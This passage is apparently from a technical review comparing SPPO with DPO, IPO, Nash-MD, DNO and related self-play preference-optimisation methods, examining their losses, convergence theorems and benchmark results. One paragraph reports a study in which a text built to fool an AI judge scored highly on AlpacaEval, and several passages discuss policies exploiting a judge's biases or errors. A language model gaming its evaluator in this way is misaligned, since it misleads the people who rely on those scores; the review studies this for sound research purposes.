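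The concern is well founded, but SPPO's loss is not the only remedy. Razin and colleagues also discuss adding a supervised fine-tuning term that rewards the winner directly, though removing pairs with similar responses worked better in their safety experiment. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a loss with such a term kept the winner's scaled log-ratio within 0.08 of zero while the loser's fell to −14.2. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Under DPO, 99.99 per cent of the winners that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in the second, compared with 10.91 per cent under the new method. The problem may also be milder in the group's experiments than in ordinary DPO, because all their runs sample from the current policy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep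 Learning* (2025) argues that pushing down a response that is already likely under the model does less damage to the others.

How strongly SPPO's loss keeps the winner's probability from falling depends on η. At the start of training, a and b are both zero, and the SPPO loss pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal force, as DPO and IPO do. The losses behave differently only once a and b have moved some way towards their targets. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so a winner's log-ratio would have to reach 500 to meet its target. If the winner's log-ratio fell to −20 and the loser's to −40, a would be −0.02 and b would be −0.04, and the upward push on the winner would be only 13 per cent stronger than the downward push on the loser. With that setting, SPPO's loss does little more than IPO's to keep the winner's probability from falling. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the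 winners' probabilities rose in their runs, so the mechanism they propose remains untested in those runs.

### Results

The main comparison uses Mistral-7B, which starts with a length-controlled win rate of 17.11 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Wu and colleagues trained it with each loss, using the same prompts and judge. The last two columns are for the model after round 3.

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length (characters) | Open LLM Leaderboard average |
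|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 2,189 | 64.52 |
| IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 2,760 | 64.72 |
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 | 66.40 |

After one round the methods are about a point apart, which could be chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts. SPPO's advantage comes from the later rounds, in which it keeps improving while IPO declines and DPO stalls. (Wu and colleagues' text puts IPO at 25.45, but their table has no IPO score above 23.78.)

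The company Snorkel AI trained a stronger rival with three rounds of DPO, also starting from Mistral-7B and using PairRM as the judge. It scores 26.39, though its answers are much longer, at 2,736 characters. SPPO beats it by 2.1 points. But Snorkel's model beats the group's own best DPO run by 2.2 points, so training details other than the loss can change the score by as much as SPPO's lead. The comparison with the group's own runs is also weakened by a difference in the information used. Their DPO and IPO losses use only the identity of the winner, whereas the SPPO loss also uses PairRM's estimate of how often each response wins. Some of SPPO's gain may come from this extra information rather than from its two targets.

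Llama-3-8B improved more, from 22.92 to 38.77 per cent, and its answers became only 9 per cent longer. Wu and colleagues report no DPO or IPO runs on this model, so the result shows that SPPO works well but not that its loss works better than DPO's or IPO's.

Other tests are less favourable to SPPO. On MT-Bench, Mistral fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59, practically level with Snorkel's 7.58. SPPO has a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge and 500 difficult user queries. It scored 23.3 there, against 20.7 for Snorkel and 12.6 for the starting model. Wu and colleagues state that SPPO also outperforms IPO on these two benchmarks, but their tables contain no IPO scores for either. Mistral's leaderboard average rose from 65.74 to 66.75 in two rounds and then slipped to 66.40, while Llama-3's rose in every round, from 68.37 to 70.29.

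When PairRM compared the trained Mistral models directly, IPO beat SPPO in the last round. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long answers, and IPO's answers were the longest. Such a bias is a good reason to distrust PairRM as a measure of quality. But PairRM's preferences also define the game that SPPO is supposed to solve, and IPO did better at that game in the last round.

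### How far the theorem reaches

Wu and colleagues prove that SPPO approaches the Nash policy, but under conditions far from those of their experiments. The theorem applies to the average of the policies produced over T rounds, and it requires an exact solution in every round and a step size η proportional to 1/√T. The experiments used an η of 1,000, three rounds and the last policy.

The inequality behind the proof gives a lower bound on the average policy's win rate against any opponent, but that bound never exceeds (1 − e^(−η))/(2η), however many rounds one runs. This limit is 47.6 per cent at η = 0.1, close to the Nash policy's 50, but only 0.05 per cent at η = 1,000.

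Exact updates of that size would also make the policy unstable. In the three-answer example, the policy would answer A almost always after the first round, then switch to C in the second and B in the fifth. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated IPO can oscillate in this way under circular preferences, when the steps are large and the responses come mostly from the current policy. Under a clear and consistent ranking, the same settings can make the policy collapse onto extreme solutions. Because IPO's ideal update can coincide with SPPO's, these risks apply to SPPO too. The actual runs probably avoided such swings because, as with SPIN, training stopped far short of the exact solution.

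The constant η/2 is a poor approximation at this setting too. It is accurate if all win rates are close to one half. If the responses have a strict order, log Z(x) approaches log((e^η − 1)/η), which for η = 1,000 is 993, not 500. A response that wins 90 per cent of its comparisons should then have a log-ratio of 900 − 993 = −93, but the SPPO loss gives it a target of 900 − 500 = +400. Its probability should fall, because nearly all the probability should go to the few responses that are better.

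Wu and colleagues acknowledge that log Z(x) is close to η in this case, and say they chose η/2 partly because human preferences can be intransitive. Their second justification comes from reinforcement learning. Methods that raise the probability of responses in proportion to their reward commonly subtract a constant baseline from the reward to reduce noise, and the baseline need not be exact. This justification fits the experiments better, because SPPO as run is close to a reinforcement-learning method whose reward is the win rate minus one half.

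### Confident judgments between similar answers

This kind of reward is only as good as the judge. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small text-embedding model to measure how similar in meaning the best and worst responses were, and found that PairRM often picks a winner with confidence even when the similarity exceeds 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. SPPO then trains the policy to separate answers that may be equally good. Razin and colleagues found the most displacement for pairs like these.

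Their correction multiplies each win rate's distance from one half by 1 − S, so the win rate moves closer to one half as the similarity S rises. With S = 0.9, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54, and the target log-ratio falls from 400 to 40. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses.

With the same judge as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, S-SPPO reaches a final length-controlled win rate of 30.84 per cent on Mistral and 40.95 on Llama-3, about two points above SPPO on each. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the Mistral result as a rise from 14.72, but that is the starting model's raw win rate, and its length-controlled rate is 17.11. After the first round S-SPPO was slightly behind SPPO on both models, and its final answers are 8 to 11 per cent longer than SPPO's. In a test on Llama-3 with another judge, correcting the win rates alone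 provided about half of the improvement. The diagnosis is plausible, but acting on it improves the scores only modestly. Very similar answers can also differ in quality, since a single "not" can make one of them wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for mathematics and code.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues' extra tests of the original SPPO models may be more informative than the correction. From the first round to the third, SPPO's Llama-3 model fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench. The researchers call the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, which is too strong for a drop of 1.2 points. But the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by seven points over the same rounds, so some of that rise may be specific to AlpacaEval. Changing the configuration of the GPT-4 Turbo judge also raised the final SPPO model's score from 38.77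 to 44.79, a larger difference than S-SPPO's whole advantage.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed a more basic weakness of AI-judged benchmarks. They wrote one text that didn't address any of the questions and submitted it as the answer to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, more than twice SPPO's best score, as well as 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The text was designed to fool the judge, and nothing suggests that SPPO's answers work the same way. But training against one AI judge can also exploit milder weaknesses that another judge shares, such as a bias towards longer answers. Wu and colleagues collected no human ratings that could rule this out.

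## How does SPPO compare with Nash-MD and DNO?

SPPO has two close competitors, Google DeepMind's Nash-MD and Microsoft's DNO (direct Nash optimization), which also look for a Nash policy without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. All three methods start from almost the same update, in which a response becomes more probable the more often it beats an opponent:

new policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) · exp(η · P(y beats opponent))

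In SPPO, the current policy π_t is both the base and the opponent. Nash-MD uses a blend of the current and initial policies for both. DNO's ideal update is the same as SPPO's, so the two differ only in how they fit a network to it and where the preferences come from.

| | Nash-MD | SPPO | DNO in theory | DNO in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Blend of current and initial policies | Current policy | Current policy | Current policy, plus GPT-4-Turbo's answer |
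| KL penalty towards the initial policy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loss | Policy gradient | Squared error for each response | Cross-entropy on the difference between two win rates | DPO |
| What provably converges | Last policy, to the Nash policy of a penalised game | Average policy | Average policy | No guarantee |
| Source of preferences | 3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons | PairRM | Any preference function | GPT-4-Turbo's ratings |

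### Average and last policies

Munos and colleagues change the game before solving it. Each player pays a KL penalty like RLHF's, weighted by τ, for moving away from the initial policy μ. The penalised game has exactly one Nash policy. To find it, Nash-MD blends the current policy with μ and then updates the blend:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix))

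The product ητ is the mixing weight. This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. The Nash policy gives each answer a probability of one third. If the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their win rates against it are 0.53, 0.41 and 0.56. With η = 1, SPPO's exact update gives (0.514, 0.274, 0.212). C's probability rises towards one third, but A's rises further above it, and the KL divergence between the Nash policy and the current one increases slightly, from 0.070 to 0.072. With the same η, a uniform initial policy and a mixing weight of 0.2, Nash-MD gives (0.478, 0.288, 0.234), and the divergence falls to 0.046.

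In this game, SPPO's exact update moves the policy away from the Nash policy in every round, whatever the step size. Each round changes the divergence by log Z(x) − η/2, which is positive unless all three win rates are equal, because the exponential function is convex. The policy therefore spirals outwards, but the average of the policies along the spiral can still approach the Nash policy if the steps are small. Wu and colleagues prove convergence only for this average. Its remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

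Using the average policy would mean storing the model from every round and picking one at random for each answer. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) have the same kind of guarantee for DNO, but they call deploying the average unrealistic. They point instead to another result, that each exact update beats the policy before it. That result doesn't ensure progress towards the Nash policy when preferences are circular. In the example, SPPO's new policy beats the old one 50.4 per cent of the time while moving away from the Nash policy. Wu and colleagues also use the last policy rather than the average.

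Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's last policy itself converges, with its divergence from the target shrinking as 1/T. The proof applies to tables that store a separate probability for every response, not to neural networks. The target is the Nash policy of a penalised game, which is a compromise with the initial model. The worked example makes Nash-MD look better than it otherwise might, because the initial policy there is already the Nash policy. If the initial policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) instead and τ is 0.2, the penalised game's Nash policy is about (0.47, 0.24, 0.29), and always answering C beats that policy 57 per cent of the time.

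A smaller τ brings the target closer to the true Nash policy but weakens the guarantee, which bounds the divergence from the target after T steps by 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their experiments. At that value, 10,000 exact steps would guarantee only a divergence below 12.5, so the policy could still be very different from the target.

### Nash-MD on summaries

Running Nash-MD on a language model requires two approximations. Blending the probabilities of whole responses would mean summing over every possible response, so Munos and colleagues blend the two models' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. They also replace the exact update with single gradient steps. Each step weights a response by its chance of winning, minus one half (which SPPO also subtracts), minus τ times its log-ratio to the initial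 policy. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this approximate version.

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers trained a preference model on 92,820 comparisons, and it matched human preferences on about 78 per cent of test pairs, against 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. They then trained policies for 10,000 steps from the same fine-tuned model, each with a fixed mixing weight. With a weight of 0 the policy plays only against itself, and with a weight of 1 it always plays against the initial model. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 Large to judge the results.

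| Mixing weight | Win rate against RLHF (%) | Win rate against self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 (initial model) | 14.8 | 21.1 |

A little blending seems to help, but a lot clearly hurts. The dip at 0.25 looks like noise, and 0.125 was the best of several settings, so its lead is probably smaller than it appears. Munos and colleagues say the experiment is not meant to rank the methods. RLHF learned from a reward model and Nash-MD from a preference model, and the two methods used different penalty strengths.

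Pure self-play is the closest method to SPPO in this experiment, although it keeps the KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. Nash-MD and self-play are trained to maximise a score that combines the preference model's judgment with this penalty. Self-play beats RLHF by 74.1 to 25.9 on that score, but PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to RLHF's only 48.9 per cent of the time. Some of this difference is expected, since RLHF never trained on that preference model. Still, a large win under the training judge can disappear under another judge, and SPPO has the same risk with PairRM.

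### DNO's two versions

In theory, DNO fits its update to pairs of responses, so that Z(x) cancels as in DPO. Let d be the first response's win rate against the current policy minus the second's, and let g be the gap between their log-ratios divided by SPPO's η. The loss is

L_DNO = −σ(d) · log σ(g) − σ(−d) · log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest when the gap g equals d. If the two responses win 90 and 10 per cent of their comparisons, d is 0.8, so training stops widening the gap when it reaches 0.8.

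In their experiments, Rosset and colleagues used a different procedure, which they describe as a carefully designed iterative DPO. In each round, the policy generated five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo generated a sixth and rated all six on a six-point scale. Only answers rated 5 or 6 could be winners in a training pair, and the loser had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the policy had generated the winner. The researchers added some pairs from earlier rounds and trained the policy on the combined set with the DPO loss.

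The DPO loss replaces σ(d) with 1, so no finite gap minimises it. Rosset and colleagues justify this by noting that multiplying the win rates and the coefficient on the log-ratios by the same number leaves the ideal update unchanged but moves the target towards 1. A factor of ten, for example, moves a target of 0.69 to 0.9997. Choosing pairs with very different ratings also raises the target, provided that a wide gap in ratings reflects a wide gap in win rates. Under that condition, DPO is a reasonable approximation.

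DNO's experiments started from Orca-2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B. Three rounds of training on UltraFeedback's prompts raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.76 to 22.59 per cent. This 11.8-point gain is close to SPPO's 11.4 points on its own Mistral model, but the starting models differ too much to rank the methods by these gains. With about ten times as many prompts and six rounds, DNO reached 33.05 per cent. The DNO abstract reports a rise from 7 to 33 per cent, but 7 is the starting model's raw win rate, and the length-controlled gain is 22.3 points.

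### Are the group's objections fair?

Wu and colleagues object that DNO's practical version doesn't use the loss derived in its theory, and that it depends on GPT-4 for both reference answers and ratings. Both descriptions are accurate. The best evidence of how much they matter is a re-implementation in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), by Tsai, Nanda and colleagues at the chip-design software company Synopsys. Their runs date from 2024 and use GPT-4o in place of GPT-4-Turbo.

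Three rounds of practical DNO raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.71 to 45.32 per cent. GPT-4o was also the judge, so the model may have gained partly by coming to resemble GPT-4o. The scores are not comparable with SPPO's, which come from another judge and another opponent. In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed parts of the procedure:

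| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always labelled the winner | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer is rated higher | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00 | 41.61 | 2,489 |

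The changes lower the score by 6 to 10 points. The last version started from a different model, so it should be compared with a run that scored 44.92. Without GPT-4o's answers, the gain over the untrained model shrinks from 12.2 points to 5.3, which supports the complaint about outside help. But the raw win rate barely changes, so almost all of the loss appears only after the length correction. Tsai and colleagues warn that nobody has validated that correction for answers as long as those the full procedure produces. They also ran each version only once.

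Another of their runs supports the complaint more directly. The policy wrote only one answer per prompt, so every training pair compared that answer with GPT-4o's, never two of the model's own. The model still scored 44.90, slightly more than with five answers per prompt. Little of DNO's gain on this benchmark seems to come from self-play.

The ratings depend less on GPT-4o. The 8B model kept 62 per cent of its length-controlled gain when Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, did the rating. However, Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the reference answers in those runs, so the result does not show how DNO performs without GPT-4o.

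The objection about the loss is harder to assess because neither team trained a language model with the derived loss. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating difference, which is supposed to justify using DPO, from one point to five. This changed the score by at most 2.4 points, so the minimum matters little in practice. There is a gap between DNO's theorem and its experiments, as the objection says, but SPPO has a similar gap.

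Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO, which scored 31.28 per cent, just below the untrained model's 31.71. They tried only two learning rates and drew no conclusion about the method from this result. Online DPO, with equally little tuning, scored 29.92.

The SPPO paper contains no runs of Nash-MD or DNO. Wu and colleagues used iterative DPO in place of DNO, arguing that the practical algorithm is essentially the same. This compares the losses fairly, because both runs learn from PairRM alone. But it leaves out the GPT-4 answers and the reuse of earlier pairs, two of the parts that made a difference in Tsai and colleagues' runs. SPPO's lead over iterative DPO is therefore not evidence that it beats DNO as Microsoft ran it.

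### Close relatives

Several other methods from 2024 use the same update as SPPO or a close variant. SPO, developed independently by Swamy and colleagues, has the same exponential update. They tested it on robotics and games, using standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that Wu and colleagues consider hard to keep stable on large language models.

REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, uses a squared error to fit the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. Wu and colleagues note that if the reward is the win rate, the only important difference from SPPO is that REBEL cancels log Z(x), while SPPO replaces it with η/2. REBEL thus avoids SPPO's inaccurate constant, but like IPO it controls only the gap between the two responses' log-ratios.

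Calandriello and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that online IPO, in which the model keeps generating its own pairs, leads to a Nash policy. Munos and colleagues equate online IPO with the self-play case of Nash-MD, where the mixing weight is zero. Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which keeps IPO's loss but draws responses from a mixture like Nash-MD's.

### Bringing back the penalty

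SPPO keeps each new policy near the previous one but doesn't limit how far it can move from the initial model, so small changes can add up over several rounds. *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tang, Yoon et al., 2025), which Gu co-authored, argues that a judge as small as PairRM may be wrong about answers unlike the initial model's, and that self-play can exploit those errors if there is no penalty for distance from that model. The paper's method, RSPO, adds this penalty to SPPO's loss.

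The effect of the penalty depends on its form. The usual KL penalty, averaged over the new policy's responses, markedly raised the raw win rate, while the opposite form, averaged over the initial model's responses, made answers shorter. Combining the two raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from SPPO's 28.53 per cent to 35.44 per cent and made its answers more varied. This 6.9-point gain is larger than SPPO's lead over the group's best iterative DPO model. Wu and colleagues had credited SPPO's update with "more robust regularization" than IPO's, but these results suggest that this regularization was not enough.

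Tang and colleagues also prove that the last policy converges to the Nash policy of the penalised game, a guarantee like Nash-MD's. This target is again a compromise between the Nash policy of the original game and the initial model. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to remove this compromise by moving the reference policy. MPO solves a penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In the earlier example, solving the game with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference and a penalty weight of 0.2 reduces the divergence from the true Nash policy from 0.070 to 0.043. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that each reset brings the policy closer to the Nash policy of the original game and that the last policy converges to it.

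The algorithm they ran instead replaces the reference policy and the opponent together at fixed intervals, so the opponent doesn't change in between. Solving each interval's problem exactly would produce SPPO's update, with η equal to one over the penalty weight, and the policy would spiral outwards in the example as before. Tang and colleagues likewise group MPO with the methods that follow SPPO's update.

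MPO's experiments are small, but their results are favourable. On safety questions, GPT-4o preferred the trained Gemma-2B model to its starting point 51.8, 69.9 and 79.5 per cent of the time after successive rounds, and a version with a fixed reference policy did worse. General ability improved only slightly, with four rounds raising Llama-3-8B's average on a harder edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 33.16 to 33.95.
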